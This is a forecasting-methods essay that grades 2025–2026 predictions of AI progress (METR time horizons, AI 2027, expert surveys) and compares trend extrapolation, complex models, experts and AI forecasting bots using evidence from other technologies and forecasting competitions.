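Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is the best-documented case, because she explained her reasoning. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was just under five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours. She knew that recent progress might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

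Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra had forecast 2.3 doublings by December, and this was already 1.3 of them. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the AI had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She also pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

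The doubling times behind these numbers can be worked out from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's long-run rate) | 18 hours |
| 5.7 months (implied by Cotra's January median) | 24 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR's rate in November 2026) | about 60 hours |
| 3 months (implied by Cotra's March guess) | 100 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Even if that figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be only about 35 hours at the end of December. Cotra's January median was therefore about half a doubling too low, though the result is within her original range. Her March guess looks about one and a half doublings too high. METR replaced many of its tasks between the earlier 12-hour estimate and the 27-hour one, so the two are not quite comparable, and the older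 tasks might have given a larger number. Still, on this evidence, Cotra's March guess was less accurate than her January forecast.

Forecasting halfway between two rates is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows which will hold, and Cotra's forecast did better than she feared. But if either rate could hold, the likely results are 18 hours or 60 hours, and a forecaster's range should cover both. Cotra's range left less than a 20% chance for the faster rate. In Todd's two bad misses, the results also fell outside his ranges.

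### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, especially in 2025. In the AI Digest survey, respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing steeply. Scores on this one stalled at 81%, although models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. The AI Futures Project's staff did well in the survey overall, with Jonas Vollmer placing 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. But each did worst on a question where he overestimated progress, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two.

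Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He wrote at the time that progress was probably faster than the historical rate, but not by much. METR later measured a horizon above eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about six months after that August.

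*AI 2027* also looked too fast at that point. Commenters replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noticed that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best AI had about 75%, and that its superexponential curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, have graded it by estimating how fast real progress is moving relative to it. At a pace of 75%, what takes nine months in the scenario takes 12 months in reality. They first estimated a pace of about 65%. In August 2026 they estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Some of the increase may come from the method, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and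 had changed how they estimated research speedups. Kokotajlo also uses the pace to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, which would be mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%.

Revenue grew faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's account. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He adds that it described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median dates, so they roughly expected events to move at somewhat less than 100% of its pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that by November METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic had exceeded the scenario's.

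The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. In its section on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives heavy priority to computing power, which the AI Futures Project counts as a miss. Its worst quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public concern. The authors think they may have picked a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year ago even though the results of the poll they used haven't changed.

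Kokotajlo had made similar mistakes before. In 2021 he wrote a story about the years up to 2026, partly by extending the growth in model size and partly by asking what the obvious next step would be for each technology. He reviewed his predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen models that reason in writing before they answer, teams of AI agents, and American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022. He expected new chip factories too soon, and he thought AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps by 2026, which it hasn't. He said he got "kind of lucky" with the exact years.

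### Scores and what they mean

Forecasters have generally been better at predicting benchmark scores than at predicting what would follow from them. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They reasoned that AI wouldn't invent truly new threats, and as far as Epoch AI knows, they were right. But they underestimated how much AI could help people with basic training, and real help of that kind was also enough for a high rating.

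Epoch AI thinks one reason is a lack of data. Benchmarks have past scores to extrapolate from, while most real-world effects don't. Benchmark tasks are also simpler than the work they represent. RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and mostly come one at a time, whereas a real AI research project may involve millions of lines of code. In Hong's test on real work, even the leading models fell short of an employee's standard.

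High benchmark scores do not always overstate what AI can do. In mathematics, Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights, but AI crossed it within months. AI revenue also grew faster than the benchmark forecasts would have suggested. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

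Accuracy on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of who is right on timelines. In the survey, respondents with later dates for human-level machines forecast the benchmarks as well as the others did. The AI Futures Project noted that the respondents' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts and median date of 2030 would "naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030, but the same argument would support the later dates too. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result over a longer period in the 2022 tournament, where people's accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

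### Limits of the record

Eighteen months is a short period for judging forecasters, and AI progress accelerated during it, so anyone who is usually bullish will look skilled. *AI 2027* and the expectation of an eight-hour horizon would have scored poorly in August 2025, but by late 2026 almost all the other forecasts score poorly instead.

The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament also overlap, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve in general. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000, which would suggest that the forecasters understood nothing about AI. It is fairer to count the four results as one large surprise, or perhaps two.

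The results also depend on which forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September, five had come due and only one had come true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. This record makes AI look badly overhyped, but famous predictions are often famous because they were extreme, and the ledger records each forecast as a hit or a miss, while Todd looks at how late the event was.

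The outcomes of some forecasts are hard to check. The judgment that the AI Futures Project's August model underestimated the pace of progress is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the estimate.

Scoring forecasts before they are due creates a less obvious bias. When AI does something years early, the error is visible immediately, as it was with the Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody can be sure that AI will fall short of a 2030 forecast until 2030. In October, for example, Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 had already proved too low, while his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the same date, which he suspects was too high, still had two months to run. Any tally taken partway through will therefore contain too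 many underestimates. The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions had the same end date, and its five benchmark medians lean only slightly towards underestimating progress.

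## How has trend extrapolation done with earlier technologies?

Forecasters have only a few years of AI predictions to score, but records for other technologies go back decades. Famous failures are a poor sample of those records, because people remember forecasts that went badly wrong and forget prices that kept falling as expected. Running hindcasts on a large collection of technologies is a better test. In a hindcast, researchers make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened.

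### Hindcasts of simple progress laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and tested six formulas for how it falls. The two best known are:

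**Moore's law: cost falls by the same percentage every year**

**Wright's law: cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles**

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, and the version here is generalised. Wright's law came from aircraft manufacturing in 1936, and the usual explanation is that producers learn by doing. The other formulas used annual production or combined several variables.

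Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. A formula that combined the two laws fit past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow by a steady percentage a year. If total production doubles every five years, costs that fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling also fall by that percentage every five years. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate, and that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

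### How fast the error grows

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how large the errors in an extrapolation are likely to be. It treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus an average change and a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. A forecaster who fits a straight line through all the data, as METR does, treats each deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

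To forecast τ years ahead, they started from the latest cost and added τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The expected squared error is roughly:

**squared error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)**

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate at one a year. The second comes from error in the slope, which the forecaster estimates by averaging over m noisy years. That error is repeated in each of the τ years, so its contribution grows with the square of τ. The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same m years, so the full formula multiplies everything by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

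With ten years of data, the formula gives:

| | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks (τ) | 1 | 10 |
| Error in the slope (τ²/m) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 20 |
| Multiplied by 9/7 | 1.4 | 25.7 |
| Typical error (square root), in units of σ | 1.2 | 5.1 |

The typical forecast error is more than four times as large at ten years as at one. Error in the estimated slope accounts for almost none of the squared error at first but half of it by year ten. In general, the slope becomes the larger source of error once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back. For a forecaster who uses only the AI data since 2024, that happens when forecasting about three years ahead.

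Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because similar shocks often came in consecutive years. They added a term for this and chose its strength to match the observed errors, so some of the agreement was guaranteed. However, a single value worked reasonably well at every horizon from one to 20 years.

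The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10% a year, with a σ of 0.15. A forecaster with ten years of data would typically miss the price ten years ahead by a factor of 2.1, or 2.9 after doubling the squared error. The trend implies that the price will fall by a factor of 2.7 over those ten years, so the typical error is about as large as the predicted fall. Even so, a forecaster who predicted only that the price would fall would be right about four times in five.

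An error of a given factor shifts a forecast date by less time when the trend is fast, as AI's is, but Farmer and Lafond's data suggest that most of this advantage disappears because technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Typically, σ was a little over three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For a fast-improving technology with ten years of data, a ten-year forecast would typically be off by about four years' worth of progress, or five and a half after doubling the squared error. With seven years of data, which is about what METR has, a three-year forecast would be off by two to three years' worth. These figures are only a rough guide for AI, because they come from unit costs and METR's trend may be steadier than most.

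Hindcasts improved when they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest window that Farmer and Lafond report in detail. That makes sense if each technology has a stable underlying rate of improvement. In AI, extrapolations from longer periods have recently done worse than those from shorter ones. If AI's underlying rate is less stable than those of the technologies in the sample, the formula understates the error in AI forecasts.

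The sample also makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop without the complete record. Products that failed early never left a long price record. Even among the technologies they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

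### Clock speeds

Trend extrapolation both succeeded and failed in the chip industry during the same period. A review, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), describes a study that fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for 2014 to 2018 fell within the study's forecast ranges.

Forecasts of clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, went badly wrong. The industry published them in roadmaps such as *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), which covered the next 15 years. Kahng (2002) reproduced the 2001 edition's clock speed forecasts in slides. Zeitzoff did the same for the 2003 edition and noted that more than 800 experts had contributed to the roadmap. The table also includes forecasts from the 2007 edition.

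| Edition | First year | Forecast for 2010 | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz (2016) |
| 2003 | 3.0 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 53.2 GHz (2018) |
| 2007 | 4.7 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 14.3 GHz (2022) |

In a talk, Naffziger (2006) showed that the "amazing frequency increases of the past decade" had levelled off by then and named power limits as one cause. The fastest mass-market processors ran at about 5 GHz in 2018, so the 2003 edition's forecast for that year was about ten times too high. They ran at just under 6 GHz in 2022, so the 2001 edition's forecast of a 5.6 GHz clock speed for 2006 was about 16 years too early.

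The engineers calculated clock speed from the time a transistor takes to switch, rather than simply extending the record of past clock speeds. They assumed that one clock cycle lasts as long as 12 basic switching steps (ITRS, *Executive Summary*, 2007). They expected transistors to switch about 17% faster each year, and until the 2005 edition they assumed that whole chips would speed up at the same rate. But faster switching uses more power, and the engineers considered 200 watts the most a chip could affordably consume. In 2007 they cut their forecast for clock speed growth to 8% a year and kept 17% for the transistors. The new forecast for 2022 was still about two and a half times too high.

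The forecast therefore failed at the step from the transistor to the chip, because the trend did not include a limit on power that applied there. AI's compute trend may run into a similar limit on energy.

The roadmap was partly a set of targets, which makes it a less clean test of forecasting. Zeitzoff describes its projections as based on meeting the goals of Moore's law, using modelling, surveys and expert judgement. The engineers also published the trend while being open about their doubts, much as AI forecasters have done with time horizons. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) called requirements with no known solution "red bricks", and reported that the plan for the wiring inside chips consisted almost entirely of them by the end of the decade.

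### Energy demand

For decades before the 1973 oil embargo, US energy use rose in step with the economy, which gave American energy forecasters an even smoother trend to extend. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares old forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Its examples include a 1963 study by the research group Resources for the Future, two government forecasts, and one by the economists Hudson and Jorgensen.

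| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 exajoules | 37% |
| US government, before the embargo | 201 exajoules | 95% |
| US government, revised in 1975 | 172 exajoules | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgensen, 1979 | 168 exajoules | 63% |

The pre-embargo forecast assumed that energy use would grow 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. After the embargo, people and companies began to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped growing in step with economic output. It grew by an average of a little over 1% a year for the rest of the century.

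An overestimate of 95% is almost exactly one doubling, which takes less than four months at the current pace of AI time horizons. At 3.6% growth a year, a doubling takes nearly 20 years, so the government forecast implied that the country would reach 103 exajoules in about 1981.

Forecasters reacted to the break too slowly. The 1975 revision took account of higher prices and new policies but removed less than a third of the error. Six years after the embargo, Hudson and Jorgensen assumed oil and electricity prices that turned out to be about right, but their forecast was still more than 60% too high. Their model didn't capture how far technology would change in response. Todd made a similar mistake in the opposite direction with his AI forecasts.

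The 1963 study forecast energy use in 1980 almost exactly. It had underestimated growth in the 1960s, but the embargo then slowed growth enough to cancel the error, and its forecast for 2000 was far off. Anyone who judged the study in 1980 would have trusted it for the wrong reason, and the same could happen with an AI forecast that matches a year or two of results.

Another forecaster, Chauncey Starr, extrapolated the growth in the share of US energy used to generate electricity. The share had been growing by 2.6% a year, which implied that it would reach 50% by 2000. The actual share that year was 33%. Starr's trend would have reached the maximum possible share, 100%, in 2027, but the article did not discuss where growth would have to stop.

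Craig and colleagues think the main weakness of trend projection is that it discourages people from looking for the causes of a trend. In the 1970s, California officials did look for the causes of growth in electricity use. Nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so they reasoned that this part of demand couldn't grow much more, and correctly concluded that growth in electricity use was likely to slow.

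### Solar power

The trend in solar power prices held, but many forecasters failed to follow it. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler writes that almost no one foresaw the exponential drop in solar prices since the late 2000s.

Forecasters using simple extrapolation foresaw a large drop in the cost of solar power. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to extend the trend in the cost of household solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. Costs had recently risen because materials had become more expensive, but the long-run trend was still downward. They projected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five. Farmer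 and Lafond later forecast the price of solar panels. Their figures imply a median of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.18. They gave only a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Official projections can depart from a trend by design. The main projection of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) assumes that current laws stay the same and that policies with an end date expire on schedule. If a solar subsidy is due to end, the projection leaves it out from then on, even if Congress has renewed it before. This is a reasonable way to show what happens without new legislation, and EIA also publishes other cases, including one with cheaper renewables. But Craig and colleagues note that other analysts widely use its annual outlook as a baseline. Anyone who treats the main projection as a prediction also assumes, perhaps without realising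 it, that no expiring policy will be renewed.

Extrapolations have sometimes underestimated progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of forecasting methods for six energy technologies in which every method, including Moore's and Wright's laws, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. By contrast, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for decades, while the actual cost was rising. Continuing the existing trend would at least have given the right direction in both cases.

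### Sudden jumps

A trend can also break when one invention far exceeds it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such cases to judge whether AI might make a sudden jump. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 1% a year and a new machine doubled it, the jump would equal about 70 years of progress.

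Grace (2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and five others clearly produced between ten and 100 years. Another 48 events seemed to move a trend at least ten years ahead of its expected path, but the evidence for them was less clear. About a third of the trends had at least one of the largest jumps.

These figures suggest that jumps are a real risk for any extrapolation, but they can't show how often a typical trend jumps because, as AI Impacts (2015) explains, the group did not choose its trends at random. Farmer and Lafond's sample also contains several clear breaks, and their error estimates include the effects of those breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The two findings are compatible because AI Impacts was looking for jumps, while Farmer and Lafond were looking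 for technologies with usable cost data.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, ten years of progress would be 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion. Even if they double every seven months, it would be a factor of more than 100,000. A new method that made time horizons 100 times longer overnight would count as only two years of progress at the faster rate, far below the survey's threshold.

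### From a quantity to a capability

Most of the successes so far are forecasts of measurable quantities, such as dollars per watt or transistors per chip. The cost hindcasts don't test forecasts of what the technology will make possible. For example, Moravec's forecast of supercomputer speed was only two years off, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware.

Forecasts of measurable quantities can also fail badly, as those for clock speed and energy use did, but forecasters can notice such failures early. The chip engineers could see within a few years that clock speeds no longer matched the projection, and they cut their forecast. Someone who forecasts a new capability may have nothing to check until the predicted date.

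The most encouraging evidence on long-range forecasts of capabilities comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which scored several authors' 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and found their accuracy "respectably high". This suggests that capabilities can sometimes be foreseen decades ahead. It is weaker evidence for AI timelines, because judging whether a technology will exist by a fixed year is easier than naming the year it will first appear. Armed forces also develop and replace equipment slowly, so some of the technology of 2020 was probably already in development in the 1990s. The study also scored published forecasts in general, not extrapolations in particular.

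Forecasts of new breakthroughs have done worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies, probably because it focused on new science. The paper suggests watching components that are already improving quickly, such as computer chips, and working out which products they will make affordable.

AI forecasters already do something similar when they extend a trend until it reaches a threshold. The method works best when someone can calculate the threshold independently. For example, an engineer designing a portable music player can work out how far memory prices must fall for the player to sell at a given price. The engineer can then extend the trend in memory prices to get a date, and use Farmer and Lafond's formula to estimate the error. Nobody can calculate the threshold for the Automated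 Coder this way, so the formula could at most estimate the uncertainty in the trend.

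## Do complex models or expert judgement do better than a simple trend?

The hindcast errors would be a reason to give up simple trends only if another method made smaller errors. Researchers have directly compared forecasting methods for decades, mostly on business and economic data.

### The Makridakis competitions

The best-known comparisons are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The organisers collect many time series, such as monthly sales figures, and hold back the last part of each. Entrants forecast the missing part by any method they like. Every method has to forecast the same series, so nobody can pick examples that suit their favourite method.

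In the first round, published in 1982, two of the simplest methods did very well: a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value after adjusting for the season, and exponential smoothing, a running average that gives more weight to recent values. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, calculated that these two methods' errors were 34% smaller on average than those of the 16 more complex methods. According to MOFC's *M1 competition*, the organisers concluded more cautiously that complex methods "do not necessarily provide more accurate forecasts than simpler ones". They also found that combining several methods usually beat using any one of them.

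The second round included five human experts who had information about the causes behind each series. The simple methods' errors were 27% smaller than the average for these experts and two complex statistical methods. In the third round the advantage shrank to about 1%. Green and Armstrong think it shrank because more entrants had adopted simple methods by then.

The fourth round, with 100,000 series, qualified the early finding. INSEAD Knowledge reported that sophisticated methods now did significantly better, but the best results came from combining several methods or mixing statistics with machine learning. Machine learning alone did badly. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) notes that all six pure machine-learning entries lost to a combination of three simple methods.

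Machine learning did much better in the fifth round. Entrants received 1,941 days of Walmart's sales, divided into 42,840 series, along with data on prices, promotions and special events, and had to forecast the next 28 days (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, call the outcome strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate than simple ones.

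Those conditions suited complex models. The series were closely related, so a model could learn from thousands of products at once how a holiday or a price cut affects sales. The forecasts were also very short compared with the data behind them. At the same ratio, METR's roughly seven years of time-horizon data would support a forecast of about five weeks, but AI forecasters extend that single series by years.

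The earlier rounds aren't a perfect match for AI either. No-change forecasts did well in them but would have done terribly on AI benchmarks. So the competitions support using simple models in general more strongly than they support any particular simple model.

### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong also looked outside the competitions and found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. In 81 of these, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

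| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple method better or similar | Extra error from complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Models of causes | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combined forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |

The review uses an unusual definition of "simple". A method qualifies if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. The review counts averaging several forecasts as simple, though Brighton and Gigerenzer disagree in the same journal issue. Cotra's biological anchors might also qualify, since each of its trends is easy to follow. The review therefore can't settle whether a straight line is better than a model like hers.

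Green and Armstrong rated the methods' simplicity themselves and called their assessments "crude", partly because the studies defined simplicity differently. Armstrong had also already concluded, in *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (1984), that sophisticated techniques brought a "negligible payoff" in accuracy. To guard against bias, the two researchers published their ratings, checked their summaries with the original researchers and repeatedly asked for evidence in favour of complexity. But their review came out before the fourth and fifth M competitions, which produced some evidence of that kind. The 27% figure is rough and applies best to problems with little data.

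### Why extra parameters can hurt

Statisticians explain results like these by dividing a forecast's expected error into three parts:

**expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise**

Bias comes from using the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line for a trend that bends. Variance is how much the forecast would change with a different sample of data. Noise is the scatter in the outcome itself, which no model can remove. Adding a parameter usually reduces bias but increases variance, because the forecaster has to estimate the extra parameter from the same data.

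This cost is much larger outside the range of the data. Suppose a forecaster has 11 evenly spaced measurements, as many as the AI models METR had measured when titotal reviewed *AI 2027*. Each measurement differs from the true trend by a random amount, typically σ. The forecaster can fit a straight line, which has two parameters, or a curve with a third parameter for the bend. If the true trend is straight, the typical errors in the fitted trend are:

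| | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Within the data | 0.4σ | 0.5σ |
| Beyond the data, by half their length | 1.0σ | 3.2σ |

The third parameter costs little within the data, but three and a half years beyond a seven-year record, it triples the error.

If the true trend bends, the curve is the better choice when the straight line would miss by more than about 3σ at that distance. Within the data, a bend of that size would separate the trend from the line by at most about 0.5σ, so random scatter would hide it and the forecaster couldn't tell that the third parameter was needed. The four curves fitted to METR's data posed much the same problem.

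Green and Armstrong describe a case in which researchers forecast television audiences for sporting events from 34 past observations. A regression with one explanatory variable had errors 37% smaller than those of regressions with two or three.

The number of variables in a model matters less than the number of weights the forecaster estimates. Green and Armstrong cite a study of nine models of US presidential elections that found that giving every variable equal weight reduced errors by 5%. Another model, which used all 27 variables from the nine models with equal weights, had errors 48% smaller than the typical model's.

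The AI Futures Project avoided some of this variance by guessing many of its 33 parameters instead of fitting them. But guesses introduce their own error, which can be large, as with the assumed bend in the time-horizon trend.

### Experts against trends

Experts could in principle do better than a trend, because they may know about a new factory or policy before it affects the data. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts from expert elicitations with forecasts from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists to estimate future costs and say how uncertain they are.

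The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, one of the institutes involved. The models' 90% ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than the median forecasts from both the experts and the past trends. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies, markets and social pressure had changed the whole energy sector.

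They warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. They could compare only a few technologies, over ten years at most. The same policies affected several of those technologies, so the five successes are not independent.

Experts may be more useful if researchers ask them to judge the inputs to a forecast rather than the final number. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. Researchers then use past technologies to convert the ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. In a test on two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

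### When the process changes

A model with few parameters has low variance, but that doesn't help if past patterns change. Castle's *Forecasting principles from experience with forecasting competitions* attributes much of the difficulty of economic forecasting to such changes. The forecasts of US energy demand failed for this reason after 1973. A complex model fitted to the old data can fail the same way.

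A simple method can adapt by giving recent data more weight, as exponential smoothing does. It will still react late, and it may project a temporary jump forward as if it were lasting. AI forecasters face the same trade-off when they choose between METR's long-run and recent doubling times.

A larger model has the best chance of beating a simple trend when it includes what causes the trend to change. The AI Futures Project, for example, modelled how AI speeds up AI research. But a model can include the right cause and still get the strength of its effect wrong. The August 2026 version included this feedback loop but did not predict November's acceleration.

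The choice of equations also affects a forecast. *The structure of technological learning* examines the cost of electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Several defensible models projected materially different costs even with the same learning rate. If it is unclear which equations are right, varying only the inputs makes a forecast look more certain than it is.

### AI forecasting systems

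Forecasters can now also get forecasts from AI systems built from language models. These systems search for news, work out how often similar events have happened, and combine several estimates into one probability.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters'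 median forecast on the market questions.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how well the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment works with superforecasters for paying clients, so it has an interest in the result. It also points out that one AI's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than those prices, and that none demonstrably beat them. AIs may therefore match superforecasters on the market questions partly because they can use the market's forecast.

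The forecasting platform Metaculus has a more current human benchmark. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots forecast the same questions. If the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is:

**score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes)**

A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages per question:

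| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave a 50% chance to something that happened, the bots would have given it 41%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 49.9%. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. In the individual rankings, though, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

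### What parity doesn't yet show

The Metaculus questions resolve within months, unlike many forecasts of dangerous AI. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, all the spring questions were about events due between January and May 2026. A new forecasting system can't build a record on ten-year questions in less than ten years. Researchers can test it on past events instead, but they have to make sure it didn't learn the answers in training.

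Skill at forecasting rare events is hard to measure even over short periods. Suppose a tournament has 99 questions, as the spring comparison did, each about an unrelated event with a 3% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 3% every time, and another says 1%. Under Metaculus's scoring rule, the second forecaster finishes ahead if fewer than two of the events occur, which has about a 20% chance of happening. An event that can happen only once, such as the arrival of the first Automated Coder, provides far less evidence of skill.

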